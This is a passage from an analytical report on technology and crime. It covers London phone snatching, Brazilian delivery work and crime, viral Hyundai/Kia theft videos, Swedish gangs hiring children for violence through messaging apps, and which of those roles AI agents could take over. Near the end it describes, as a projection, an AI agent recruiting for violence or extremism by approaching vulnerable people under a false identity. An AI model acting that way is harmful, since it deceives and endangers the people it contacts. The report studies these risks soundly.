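| 2023 | 52,820 | 14,326 | 67,146 |
| 2024 | 70,249 | 11,125 | 81,374 |
| 2025 | 61,292 | 10,207 | 71,499 |

Over these two years robberies fell by 29 percent, while thefts from the person, which include snatching and pickpocketing, rose by 16 percent. Offenders seem to have moved toward crime that needs less confrontation. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, as cited by Neighbourhood Watch, estimated that thieves snatched phones or bags from 78,000 people in a year, an increase of 153 percent. The estimate is based on people's own accounts of their experience of crime, so it doesn't depend on reports to the police.

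Few of these thieves face charges. iDrop News' *London Smartphone Theft Continues to Spiral Out of Control* reports that a freedom of information request by the campaign group Crush Crime found 116,000 stolen phones and 169 suspects charged. That is about one charge for every 690 phones, though one suspect may have stolen many. If we treat this as q, and a thief clears £100 on each phone, the punishment would have to feel like losing £69,000 to make the theft not worth the risk. Calling the police evidently does little once a thief on a bike is out of sight.

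### How stolen phones keep their value

Locks reduce V only if nobody can bypass them or find a buyer who doesn't care that a phone is locked. Farrell warned in 2015 that kill switches might have the same problem as blacklisting if they disabled phones only temporarily. The Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*, from March 2026, describes a trade in which criminals export stolen phones, reactivate them and resell them within days, sometimes for more than they cost new in Britain.

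This trade is highly organised. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes a single network that smuggled up to 40,000 phones to China between 2024 and 2025. It puts this at around 40 percent of the phones stolen in London at the time, though the share would be nearer a quarter if the smuggling lasted for both full years. Another gang paid hundreds of pounds to children as young as 14 to steal phones, with incentives promoted on social media. Snatching a phone takes very little skill, and social media make it easy to find people willing to do it. Others do the harder work of reactivating the phones and shipping them abroad. London's evidence therefore supports the hypothesis for the street thefts themselves, but they pay as well as they do because of people with skills and contacts.

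Better locks may also be changing how criminals make money from stolen phones. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), early data indicate that criminals increasingly contact victims after the theft, pose as a trusted organisation and try to get the passwords or account details that would unlock the phone. Some threaten the victims. Access can be worth more than the handset, since many people pay and bank with their phones. Ruda and colleagues cite an estimate that the personal data on an average phone were already worth £760 in 2011. Counts of stolen phones don't include money that a thief later takes from an account, so phone theft could fall while victims' losses rose.

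Phone theft is falling in London for now. The Metropolitan Police recorded 39,793 offences from January to August 2026, down 19 percent from 49,136 in the same months of 2025. Apple strengthened its locks worldwide earlier in the year and began sharing information about stolen phones with the police. The force says a significant number of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated.

It is too early to credit Apple with most of the fall. Phone theft dropped by 12 percent in 2025, before the change. It was about 21 percent lower in January to May 2026 than a year earlier, and the police figures imply a fall of about 16 percent for June to August. The decline therefore did not speed up after Apple and the police announced their agreement in June. Police had also sent large numbers of officers, drones and fast e-bikes to the worst areas, which should raise q. The Metropolitan Police's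 *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing* reports that vehicle offences fell by 9 percent in the year to June, which phone locks can't explain. The "four-year low" in the force's October headline refers to 3,963 offences in August 2026, still 20 percent more than in August 2022.

### A delivery app that competed with crime

London gangs used social media to offer teenagers piecework stealing phones, while iFood, Brazil's largest food delivery platform, offered young men legal piecework. Its couriers choose their own hours and earn a fee for each delivery. In 2020, 95 percent of delivery drivers were men, the average age was 29 and about half had not finished high school, which is close to the profile of people who commit street crime. Drivers earned about 25 reais an hour, 65 percent more than in the other jobs open to them.

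With better-paid delivery work available, an offender gives up more income while looking for someone to rob, which raises s, the search cost, and during the robbery itself, which raises c. F may rise too, because an arrest would interrupt a steady income. But delivery work could have increased robbery instead, since it leaves couriers idle between orders, gives them a reason to be almost anywhere and takes poor young men into rich neighbourhoods every day. Brazilian newspapers have reported on robbers in delivery uniforms, and iFood has published a statement about the problem.

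Frankenthal (2025), in *The Gig Economy and Crime*, tested which effect was larger. iFood began operating in 2012 and reached 227 municipalities in São Paulo state by 2019, some years before others. Frankenthal matched this rollout to 6.2 million police reports of theft, burglary and robbery from 2010 to 2019, then compared changes in crime between municipalities that got the platform earlier and later. The main sample covers municipalities with more than 50,000 residents. The model is

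expected crimes<sub>mt</sub> = exp(α<sub>m</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + β·Post<sub>mt</sub>)

where α<sub>m</sub> and δ<sub>t</sub> do the same job for municipalities and years as the county and year terms in Edlund and Machado's model, and Post equals one once iFood has arrived and zero before. Frankenthal estimates β at −0.104 and reads this as a fall of 10.4 percent, or about 529 fewer offences per municipality each year. (The exact conversion is 9.9 percent.) The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 13 percent. Non-violent crime fell by 17.2 percent. Violent crime fell by 4.5 percent, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

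The comparison assumes that crime would have followed the same trend in both groups if iFood had never arrived. The trends were similar beforehand, and the fall began a year after the platform arrived and grew as more restaurants joined. People in the industry told Frankenthal that platforms chose where to expand based on market size, not crime. The estimate stays between 8.8 and 11.3 percent when larger and richer municipalities are allowed to follow their own trends.

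About half of all orders come in around lunch and dinner, so a courier who skips those hours gives up more income. If the price of time matters, crime should fall most then. Frankenthal divided the hours of the day into four groups by delivery demand and estimated the change in crime for each:

| Hours of the day | All crime | Non-violent | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietest for deliveries | +4.4% | −7.6% | +9.8% |
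| Second quietest | −8.8% | −15.4% | −3.5% |
| Second busiest | −12.1% | −14.9% | −9.2% |
| Busiest | −19.1% | −22.9% | −16.7% |

A gradual trend in policing or the economy seems unlikely to follow mealtimes this closely. Non-violent crime fell even in the quietest hours, which suggests that having more money also matters, regardless of what an hour of work would pay at that moment. Violent crime rose in those hours, which looks as if some of it shifted from other times of day, but few crimes happen then. The increase shrinks to 4.3 percent and is no longer statistically significant when Frankenthal allows the effect to vary with the usual amount of crime at each hour.

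Crime may instead have fallen because customers who ordered dinner stayed at home, where nobody could rob them on the way to a restaurant. Frankenthal answers that indoor crime fell about as much as outdoor crime. That doesn't rule this out, because people who eat at home also guard their homes against burglars, especially at mealtimes. The geography is better evidence. If customers staying in had caused the fall, it should have been largest where they live. Yet crime fell by 10.8 percent in the square kilometres where iFood made deliveries and by 12.4 percent in those without a recorded delivery, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

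Crime fell most in the poorest neighbourhoods, where couriers disproportionately live. Offenders tend to commit crimes close to home, so couriers who might otherwise have stolen would probably have done so there. Crime in these neighbourhoods fell by 17 percentage points more than in the richest ones, and violent crime fell by 26.7 percent. They had started with about 50 percent more crime per person than the richest neighbourhoods.

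Crime also fell in the areas that order the most food, which is evidence against the newspapers' fear that delivery work would bring crime into them. This was true even in the most unequal municipalities, where couriers were most likely to enter neighbourhoods they would not otherwise have visited. The measure is fairly crude, since a single recorded delivery puts a square kilometre in the delivery group, so it could miss a shift toward a few wealthy streets. Frankenthal also found no sign that crime changed in neighbouring municipalities without iFood, but that estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from an 11 percent fall to a 17 percent rise.

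Police reports show where and when a crime happened but not whether the offender would have taken a delivery job, so Frankenthal has to infer from times and places that couriers were giving up theft. The data also leave out fraud and drug dealing, so a switch from robbery to online fraud would look like a fall in crime.

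## Car thefts spread by social media videos

Snatching a phone takes almost no instruction, but most people don't know how to start a car without its key. Between 2021 and 2023, many young Americans learned to do this with certain Hyundais and Kias, apparently often from short videos. The resulting thefts are the clearest case of easily available instructions reducing the skill a crime requires. Researchers still disagree about how many of the thefts the videos caused, and repairs to the cars explain only part of the later decline.

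### A weakness that thieves had mostly overlooked

An immobiliser is an electronic device that stops an engine from starting unless the right key is present. In the 2011 model year it was standard on 92 percent of the models other brands sold in the United States but only 17 percent of Hyundai and Kia models, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). The two companies did not make it standard on every model until 2023. By then, about 9 million of their cars on American roads lacked one.

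For years this had little effect on thefts. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that analyses insurance claims, reports in *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) that theft claims for these cars were close to the national average before 2020. Presumably few would-be thieves knew about the weakness.

In 2021 a loose group of Milwaukee teenagers who called themselves the Kia Boys began posting videos that showed how to steal Hyundais and Kias. Shapiro (2023) reports in *Challenging A Viral Vehicle Theft Dare* that thefts of the two brands in the Milwaukee area rose by 542 percent that year. The videos reached a national audience in the early summer of 2022. By the second half of 2023, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias were more than 11 times as frequent as in the first half of 2020, and more than 8 times as frequent as claims for other brands.

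In the inequality pV > s + c + qF, a good instructional video raises p, a beginner's chance of success. The search cost, s, was already tiny because anyone could recognise a vulnerable model from the pavement. Joyriders also don't need to cash out, since they aren't looking for a buyer. Choosing a victim by the model of car is almost pure opportunistic targeting. A car also stayed vulnerable after a theft. *‘Performance crime’ on TikTok and YouTube is driving up car thefts* (Lauer and Hadero, 2023) describes a Chicago woman whose Kia was stolen twice in one day, the second time from outside the repair shop.

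### Evidence that the videos mattered

Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of Hyundais and Kias with thefts of other cars in 60 cities, before and after searches for "Kia boys" jumped in June 2022. Leaving out controls for temperature and unemployment, the model is

expected thefts<sub>ict</sub> = exp(β·KH<sub>i</sub>·Post<sub>t</sub> + α<sub>ic</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub>)

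where i is the group of cars (Hyundai and Kia, or all others), c is the city and t is the month. KH equals one for Hyundais and Kias, and Post equals one from June 2022. The α and γ terms do the same job as the place and year terms in Frankenthal's model, so a general rise in car theft during the pandemic doesn't count toward β. Rollins estimates β at 2.022. Since exp(2.022) is about 7.55, thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose by about 655 percent relative to other cars. In a typical city, that meant an increase from about 10 a month to 75. Over 15 months, it came to about 64,000 additional thefts across the 60 cities.

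The two groups of cars had followed similar trends until June 2022, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the videos from the effects of news coverage of them or of friends passing the method on. Rollins therefore also used data on Facebook friendships to test whether the method spread from Milwaukee through social networks. The increase in Hyundai and Kia thefts was about 54 percent larger in cities with more friendships in Milwaukee. This is better evidence that the method spread through social ties than that video was essential, because friends can also tell each other about the method without posting videos.

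Most of the additional car theft looks like new crime, rather than thieves switching from other cars or other crimes. Thefts of other makes rose by about 20 percent in well-connected cities relative to the rest, perhaps because police were overstretched or because new thieves also tried other cars. In a larger sample of 825 police departments, Rollins found no significant change in violent or drug crime. Vandalism increased, probably because some attempts to steal cars failed.

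### Thefts that came before the videos

Rollins left Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee out of the 60-city comparison because Hyundai and Kia thefts had already surged there. That is reasonable for estimating what happened when the videos reached other cities, but it excludes places where the theft method had spread without a national audience.

Los Angeles is the best-documented example. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a study of police records led by P. Jeffrey Brantingham of UCLA. Weekly thefts of the Hyundai Sonata began rising sharply in February 2021 and reached 94 that April, up from a pre-pandemic average of about 37. Increases in thefts helped predict later national searches for "Kia boys", but the searches did not help predict thefts. Brantingham and his colleagues think the method spread mainly by word of mouth. They don't rule out some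 influence from social media, and weekly thefts did peak at 134 in August 2022, soon after the videos took off.

Theft of other cars was rising too. Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* that car thefts in Los Angeles began their steepest climb in August 2019, before the pandemic, and rose from about 48 a day to 76 by October 2021. Hyundais and Kias made up about 3 percent of thefts in the late 2010s and, according to police figures that USAFacts cites, 13 percent in 2021. They therefore accounted for roughly 8 of the 28 additional thefts a day, and other makes for the rest.

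The crime analyst Jeff Asher was early to argue that a TikTok video caused the national surge. He told Michigan Public (2024) that the crime had "an obvious cause". He has since become less sure. In *Why Didn’t Auto Theft Surge Everywhere All At Once?*, Asher (2026) still finds the link convincing in New Orleans, where Hyundai and Kia thefts started rising on 12 July 2022, the day someone posted the video. But car theft in Baltimore tripled about a year later, almost overnight, and some other cities also had no surge until well into 2023. Hyundais and Kias made up less than 3 percent of the vehicles stolen during a surge in Portland in 2021, and their share rose only from July 2022.

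These findings can be reconciled. The method spread locally without the internet in a few cities, and the videos then seem to have spread it to many more places within months. Michael Scott, a former St. Louis police officer who directs the Problem-Oriented Policing Center, told Lauer and Hadero that a simple way of stealing General Motors cars had spread around the country in the 1990s, when a thief still had to know or meet someone who had worked it out. He thinks social media made such methods spread faster and more widely. This doesn't explain the late surges, whose timing Asher calls a mystery.

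### Crime as a performance

Some of the thieves also wanted an audience. Performance crime is crime that people commit at least partly to be seen, usually by filming it and posting the video. The attention adds to V even if the thief abandons the car an hour later. A popular video can therefore make a crime more attractive by teaching the method and by showing viewers how much attention they might get.

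Rollins looked for this motive in arrests. After June 2022, arrests for car theft rose more in cities with closer ties to Milwaukee, and the difference depended heavily on age:

| Age of people arrested | Additional rise in well-connected cities |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 27% |
| 18 to 25 | 33% |
| 26 to 30 | 13% |
| 31 to 35 | No significant rise |

Before the videos spread, the median age at arrest for car theft was 31. Rollins argues that attention was probably the main incentive, since younger people care more about impressing their peers and the thefts did not lead to other kinds of crime. But younger people use social media more, so they were more likely to see the instructions. The arrest data can't separate the two explanations.

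According to Lauer and Hadero, criminologists also warned that arrests may exaggerate the role of teenagers, because inexperienced thieves are easier to catch. Rollins partly avoids this problem by comparing cities, since the difference between them should not change much if teenagers are easier to catch everywhere. But the estimate for minors is noisy, and none of this shows what share of all the thefts teenagers committed. TikTok said there was no evidence that such challenges had ever "trended" on its platform.

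By May 2023, the federal road safety regulator had linked the theft trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

### Repairing the cars

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software upgrade that stops the engine from starting without the key, provided the driver has locked the car with the key fob. Upgraded cars also get a window sticker to warn off thieves. HLDI compared claims for upgraded cars with claims for eligible cars that had not received the upgrade, and later repeated the analysis with another year of data:

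| | Data to December 2023 | Data to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | 53% lower | 46% lower |
| Theft of the whole vehicle | 64% lower | 52% lower |
| Vandalism claims | 61% higher | 50% higher |
| Eligible Hyundais upgraded | 30% | 41% |
| Eligible Kias upgraded | 28% | 40% |

The whole-vehicle figure is the better test of the software because theft claims also cover parts and belongings stolen from inside the car. In July 2024, the carmakers already estimated that about 60 percent of the cars had been upgraded. HLDI's lower figures may include cars that had since been scrapped.

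Owners chose whether to get the upgrade, so these differences could partly reflect who upgraded. HLDI adjusted for the vehicle model, the state, how built-up the area was, the driver's age, sex and marital status, and several other factors. It had no data on who parked in a locked garage or took care to lock the doors. Careful owners might have been more likely to upgrade, which would make the software look more effective than it is, but owners in high-theft neighbourhoods also had more reason to upgrade, which would make it look less effective.

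Upgraded cars had fewer thefts but much more vandalism, which suggests that thieves were still reaching these cars, damaging them and failing to drive them away. If thefts were lower only because the owners were careful and parked somewhere safe, vandalism should have been lower too. The owners still had to pay for broken windows and damaged doors, but a vandalism claim usually costs far less than a stolen car.

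But the upgrade can't directly explain most of the later decline. By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen by about 70 percent from their peak in mid-2023. If 40 percent of cars had the upgrade and it cut their claims by 46 percent, total claims would fall by only 0.40 × 0.46, or about 18 percent. If 60 percent had it, as the carmakers report, the drop would be about 28 percent. Claims for cars without the upgrade were falling too, which HLDI attributes partly to thieves giving up on these brands, and that would be a diffusion of benefits. The fad may also have passed.

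Car theft has also declined overall. News 12's *AAA* (2026) reports a record 1,020,729 thefts nationwide in 2023 and 659,880 in 2025, a fall of 35 percent. In the first half of 2026, thefts fell by another 21 percent compared with a year earlier, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026). But the general decline is too small to explain the fall in Hyundai and Kia thefts. Theft claims for these cars fell by 56 percent between the second halves of 2023 and 2024, while thefts nationwide fell by 17 percent in 2024, according to Strong's *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*. The Elantra was still the most stolen vehicle in the country in 2025.

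Brantingham and his colleagues expect thefts of vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles to stay above normal until about 2042, because old Honda Civics and Toyota Camrys stayed attractive to thieves for 20 to 30 years after their makers fitted anti-theft chips to new ones. They also expect the risk to move to poorer neighbourhoods as the cars change hands. Thefts could return to normal sooner if the software upgrade, which the older Hondas and Toyotas never had, keeps working. But HLDI's claims data could make the recovery look better than it is, because they leave out owners who have dropped theft cover, as owners of old, cheap cars often do.

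### Removing the videos

Hyundai and the National Insurance Crime Bureau asked social media companies to take the videos down. TikTok and YouTube removed many of them, but new ones kept appearing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert who had advised TikTok on content, called this a "Whack-A-Mole problem". The TikTok video that Asher describes was online for only two weeks, but claims kept rising for about another year.

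No study has measured how many thefts the removals prevented. Rollins's results suggest that fast removal could have helped, because cities with more exposure to the videos had more thefts. It would also have reduced the performers' audience. But people who saw a video before it was deleted could still use the method and teach it to friends. The same problem arises with ready-made tools for computer break-ins, which people can copy and share. Repairing a car protects it even if many people know the method.

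Milwaukee had some success with a much simpler fix. In the summer of 2021, its police began giving Hyundai and Kia owners free steering wheel locks supplied by the carmakers. Thefts in the area started falling that August and were 33 percent lower in 2022 than in 2021, even as the videos spread to the rest of the country. The locks may not explain the whole drop, since thefts might have fallen from such a high peak anyway. Because of the earlier 542 percent rise, thefts in 2022 were still more than four times as common as in 2020.

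## Violence for hire arranged through messaging apps

Gangs in Sweden use the same kinds of platforms as the people who posted the Kia videos, but they hire strangers for a particular shooting or bombing rather than teaching a method for strangers to use as they like. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls such hiring violence as a service. It is a form of crime as a service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access or labour to people who could not supply them themselves.

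Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* describes the four roles into which Europol divides violence for hire. An instigator orders the attack and pays for it, usually from another country. A recruiter finds someone to carry it out, mostly through encrypted messaging apps and gaming or chat platforms. An enabler arranges weapons, transport or lodging. The perpetrator commits the violence, and in many cases is now a minor with no criminal record. Because different people fill these roles, a perpetrator caught by the police may know little about who ordered the attack.

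### A hired gunman in Huddersfield

In March 2025 Johannes Natland, an 18-year-old from Stavanger, Norway, flew to Manchester on an emergency passport to kill someone for €25,000. Police have never identified the intended victim. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot*, he was acting for the Foxtrot Network, a Swedish criminal group with links to the Iranian state.

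According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Norwegian man convicted of conspiracy to commit murder in UK* (2026), Natland received the offer through social media while he was still in Norway. Someone using the name "Agent 47", presumably after the assassin in the *Hitman* video games, told him which flight to take, where in Huddersfield to pick up money and which hotel to book. He then collected two guns hidden in nearby woodland. Vaughan's *Norwegian teenager found guilty of flying to UK to carry out hit* (2026) reports that the gang recruited him only days before his arrest. A Norwegian court has sentenced a 17-year-old, who was younger than Natland, to 14 years for helping to recruit him.

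Natland told his girlfriend that he was going to kill someone, and sent her and his friends pictures of the guns. Armed officers arrested him in his hotel room early on 19 March, the day of the planned killing. Counter Terrorism Policing credits close work with the Norwegian police for stopping him, so his boasting may not have led to his arrest, but it helped to convict him. He told the court that he had meant to shoot himself in the foot to get out of the job without refusing it. The jury didn't believe him, and in October 2026 he received a 20-year sentence (AsiaOne, *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years in prison for plotting murder*, 2026). When the plot failed, the gang seems to have lost two guns, some ammunition and the £2,000 in cash that police found with him.

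### Why gangs hire beginners

Camila Salazar Atias, a criminologist at the Swedish youth organisation Fryshuset, told Al Jazeera's *Ready to murder?* (2025) that career criminals used to carry out gang shootings, and that gangs now use children they regard as "disposable". Swedish law makes children attractive to gangs because courts can't convict anyone under 15 and usually send offenders aged 15 to 17 to secure youth care instead of prison.

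An instigator who hires a beginner accepts a lower chance of success, p in the inequality pV > s + c + qF. The crime can still be worthwhile for the instigator because the recruit bears most of the expected punishment, qF, and messaging apps make it easy to find a replacement. The instigator may not have to pay for a failed attempt either. In one case from the summer of 2024, a recruiter told a 13-year-old that he would be paid only if his victim died. So it isn't clear that a contract killing now requires less skill. Instigators may instead tolerate more failures because someone else suffers the consequences.

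Police recovered that 13-year-old's messages. A recruiter added him to a private group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and asked whether he was ready to murder someone. Other users soon joined and offered him mentoring and money. They told him they could get him out of the care facility where he would be sent afterwards, and the recruiter warned that they would find him if he disappeared with the gun. Group members also sent him YouTube videos on how to handle a pistol. Within 48 hours of joining the group, he had shot a man, who survived. Police arrested the boy shortly afterwards, and he went into state care.

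Investigators think he had probably answered an advertisement. In late 2024 Telegram, another messaging app, closed a channel with about 11,000 members on which gangs had advertised such jobs. One list offered 800,000 to 1 million kronor ($85,000 to $107,000) for a murder in Malmö and 30,000 to 50,000 kronor for throwing a grenade there. Other offers were much lower. The Star's *Despair in Sweden as gangs recruit kids as contract killers* (2024) describes a police file in which a 19-year-old offered an 11-year-old 150,000 kronor for a killing. These figures are only offers, and a child in custody would have difficulty collecting the money.

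Salman Khan, who runs a Fryshuset programme for children leaving gangs, told Al Jazeera that ten years ago a recruiter had to go wherever children were. Finding a perpetrator has therefore become easier. The instigator usually chooses the victim for who he is, such as a rival or someone who owes money. But gangs recruit opportunistically, looking for children who are easy to reach and poorly protected, much as county lines gangs do. Al Jazeera reports that recruiters use the location tags on social media posts to find children in residential care homes.

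Sometimes an instigator doesn't choose a specific victim. B.T.'s *Tilrejsende svensker sagde ja til rockeres bestilling af drab* (2026) reports a Danish case in which two men with ties to the Hells Angels and one of its support groups hired an 18-year-old Swede to shoot any member of a rival gang in Copenhagen. Over two days they gave him food, a toothbrush, a phone, an electric bike and finally a pistol, but a police patrol stopped him on his way to the square where he was to find a victim. An appeal court upheld his ten-year sentence in July 2026.

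### What goes wrong

The use of beginners also explains some of the chaos in these cases. Al Jazeera used court documents to reconstruct a plot from July 2023, in which Foxtrot sent two boys aged 14 and 16 by train to the northern city of Sundsvall. Police later concluded that the boys' target was probably a 21-year-old rapper with links to a rival network. An adult enabler had rented a flat, where a 15-year-old joined them. The boys argued about who should have which gun, one gun went off by accident, and they panicked and hid the weapons in the woods.

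The next day three adults kidnapped the boys in the city centre. About a dozen people, including the rapper, tortured them for hours. The 15-year-old escaped. The attackers stabbed the other two and left them to die in a forest, but both survived. Nobody has established how the rapper learned of the plan, so the accidental shot may not be what revealed it. A court later convicted the two older boys of planning a murder and of weapons offences. The 14-year-old was below the age of criminal responsibility.

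Inexperienced gunmen also shoot the wrong people. In March 2025 a teenager recruited by a gang opened fire on friends leaving a gym in the Stockholm area and killed 16-year-old Rio Berg. Berg's mother said in ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) that her son had simply been in the wrong place. Europol warned of this risk in its 2025 threat assessment because perpetrators increasingly know little about their victims or the surroundings. Hiring strangers plausibly makes such mistakes more common, but no figures compare recruits with experienced gunmen. Bystanders also died before online recruitment took off. Marley Ogilvie, a 19-year-old who had no part in any gang, was shot dead in a friend's car in Stockholm in 2015.

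These cases probably exaggerate how often recruits fail, because journalists have much more to work from when a plot collapses and leaves suspects, phones and a court file than when a killer gets away.

### From Sweden to the rest of Europe

Swedish gangs began using the same method in neighbouring countries. OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025) reports that authorities had linked at least 25 violent acts in Denmark to Swedish networks. The youngest recruit in a Danish case so far was 15 years and two months old when he ran away from home in Linköping and agreed to come to Denmark. Jyllands-Posten's *Svensk dreng kendes skyldig i sag om bestilling af drab* (2026) reports that he received a loaded pistol, a latex mask, gloves and an electric bike over three days in a flat outside Copenhagen. In November 2026 a court found him guilty of attempted murder, although he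 said he had never accepted the job. It also convicted a 29-year-old enabler who had found the flat and bought the boy's groceries.

In April 2025 Europol set up a task force called GRIMM to pursue these networks across borders. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* reports 193 arrests in its first six months, which divide by role as follows:

| Role | Arrests | Share |
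|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators, including people planning attacks | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers | 40 | 21% |
| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| Instigators | 6 | 3% |

This table doesn't count everyone in the trade, because GRIMM looks for organisers and local police often arrest gunmen without its help. Recruiters also leave a trail of messages, which can make them easier to trace. The number of instigators may be small because few people order attacks, because those who do are hard to reach, or both. One instigator or organiser can be behind a lot of violence. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) describes a 21-year-old Swede whom police arrested in Spain that August on suspicion of involvement in around 20 serious violent offences. He allegedly trained young recruits himself, which suggests that some gangs still think training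 is worthwhile.

By the end of its first year, GRIMM had made 280 arrests and identified 1,417 people and more than 14,000 accounts linked to the trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026). If 193 of the arrests came in the first six months, 87 came in the second six. Arrests depend on when long investigations finish and how many officers work on them, as well as on how much crime there is, so this drop would not show that violence for hire had fallen by more than half.

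The same caution applies to evidence of spread between countries. *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026) mentions a Dutchman accused of driving the getaway car for two minors suspected of a string of explosions in Germany, and a minor arrested in Sweden over a shooting outside a Dutch prison. Such cases establish that the model crosses borders, but not how fast it is spreading, because GRIMM itself has grown. It had eight member countries at its launch (Riehle, 2025, *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*) and now has 11, and more cases will be found as more police forces look for them.

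### How many children, and who recruits them

Swedish figures on suspects' ages point to a real increase in the use of children. Al Jazeera reports that police arrested 66 children aged 13 or 14 between January and August 2025, up from 27 in the same months of 2024. The number of children under 15 suspected of involvement in murder plots rose from 36 in 2023 to 109 in the first 11 months of 2024 and 158 in the same months of 2025, according to The European Conservative's *Shootings Are Down in Sweden*.

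Yet killings in Sweden became less common. *Statistics from the judicial system*, published by the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå), records 84 cases of lethal violence in 2025, eight fewer than in 2024 and well below the ten-year average of 109. The two trends are compatible if gangs gave children work that adults used to do, or if more plots failed. Police may also have become better at finding plots early and identifying everyone in a group chat, which would produce more suspects from the same number of plots. Bombings did increase, from 136 detonations to 181 in the first 11 months of the year, so gangs had not necessarily become more peaceful.

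In *Children under 15 who commit serious offences*, Karlsson and Westlund (2025) examined police investigations of children below the age of criminal responsibility. Brå drew a sample of 430 children, mostly from 2023, and had social services files for half of them. Murders and attempted murders were very rare. The most common offence was assault, usually against an acquaintance of about the same age. Just over a quarter of the boys had some involvement in a criminal network. These boys more often used weapons and more often had accomplices at least three years older.

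The sample dates mostly from 2023, so it largely misses the later growth in murder plots, but it is still useful evidence about who gets drawn into serious crime. Nearly nine in ten of the children were already known to social services before the offence, and half had been reported to them before the age of 12. The children whom police investigate for serious offences still come disproportionately from poor areas and troubled homes. Al Jazeera reports that gangs can now target children from any background and neighbourhood, which may be true of who sees the advertisements.

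An earlier interview study, Brå's *Children and youth in criminal networks* (2023), also suggests that recruiters are not always strangers who contact children by phone. It found that older youths groom younger children, and that children who join a network take part in serious crime at once instead of working up to it. Apps make children easier to reach, but someone a child already knows may do the persuading. Friends and acquaintances probably matter here, as they did in spreading the Kia method. The 14- and 16-year-old in the Sundsvall plot, for example, had met in a residential care home.

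FBC News' *Sweden prepares prisons for 13-year-old gang killers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Swedish government was preparing to imprison children under 15 for the worst crimes, over the objections of some experts and lawmakers. The threat of prison might deter a 13-year-old who believes he would otherwise be out of care within weeks. But it might also displace recruitment to younger children, and one gang member had already made an offer to a boy of 11.

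### Which roles an AI agent could take over

Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that AI and the number of young people online had created "heaven for criminal networks". This is a general warning rather than a documented case of an AI agent hiring someone for violence, and every recruiter in the cases above was a person.

The most relevant analysis, *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), is about extremists. It starts with the work involved in recruiting people personally. A Malaysian member of Islamic State, for instance, built his following on Facebook and Telegram by cultivating sympathisers himself. A chatbot can take over much of the conversation. Yeo argues that an agent could also identify vulnerable people, approach them under a false identity and draw them into private groups, on a scale no human recruiter could match.

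Yeo presents this as a projection and says there is no evidence so far of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. In the nearest cases, people talked to chatbots on their own initiative. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, had formed a romantic attachment to one, and Singapore detained two teenagers in 2024 who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots reinforced beliefs these people already held.

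Of the four roles in violence for hire, the recruiter's looks the easiest to automate, since most of the work is writing messages. An agent could in principle hold many such conversations at once, but it is less clear how much this would add. Europol already describes a ready supply of young people looking for assignments, and in one chat that Swedish police published, somebody asks for a job in Stockholm, "just no murder". Gangs also have cheap human recruiters, some no older than 15. When recruits are already easy to find, making the search even easier changes few decisions. And a recruiter's threats work because the child believes that a gang will come and find him, which software can't do by itself.

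Automation might matter more for who gets caught. Recruiters made up 44 percent of GRIMM's early arrests, and each of them might lead police to an instigator. An instigator who used an AI agent instead of a recruiter would have one fewer accomplice who could betray him, although the agent's operator might hold records that police could obtain.

An enabler's work is harder to hand over entirely to an AI agent. An agent could book a train or a room, but someone has to supply the gun and leave it where the perpetrator can collect it. Europol reports that organisers already recruit people in group chats for single tasks such as surveillance or logistics. An agent could perhaps do the same, or hire someone who believed the task was an innocent errand. This is conjecture, and people would still have to do the physical work.

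The perpetrator has to be a person for the same reason. So does the instigator, who supplies the motive and the money. More worryingly, an agent might let someone without a gang act as instigator by finding people to fill the other three roles. He would still need a source of weapons and a recruit who trusted him to pay, both of which a gang's reputation currently provides.

Yeo proposes banning AI agents from making first contact with people, and asks platforms to tie each account to a human being. Tying accounts to people would also hinder human recruiters, since GRIMM found roughly ten accounts for every person it identified. A ban on first contact would do less against violence for hire than against extremist recruitment, because many of the children make first contact themselves by answering an advertisement.

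## Burglars and robbers who choose targets online or ask a chatbot

A burglar can do the job himself but has to choose a house, whereas a Swedish gang that orders a shooting usually knows its target and needs someone to carry it out. Maps and social media could help the burglar choose, and a chatbot could help him plan. It is hard to find out how often burglars use any of these tools.

### What burglars look for

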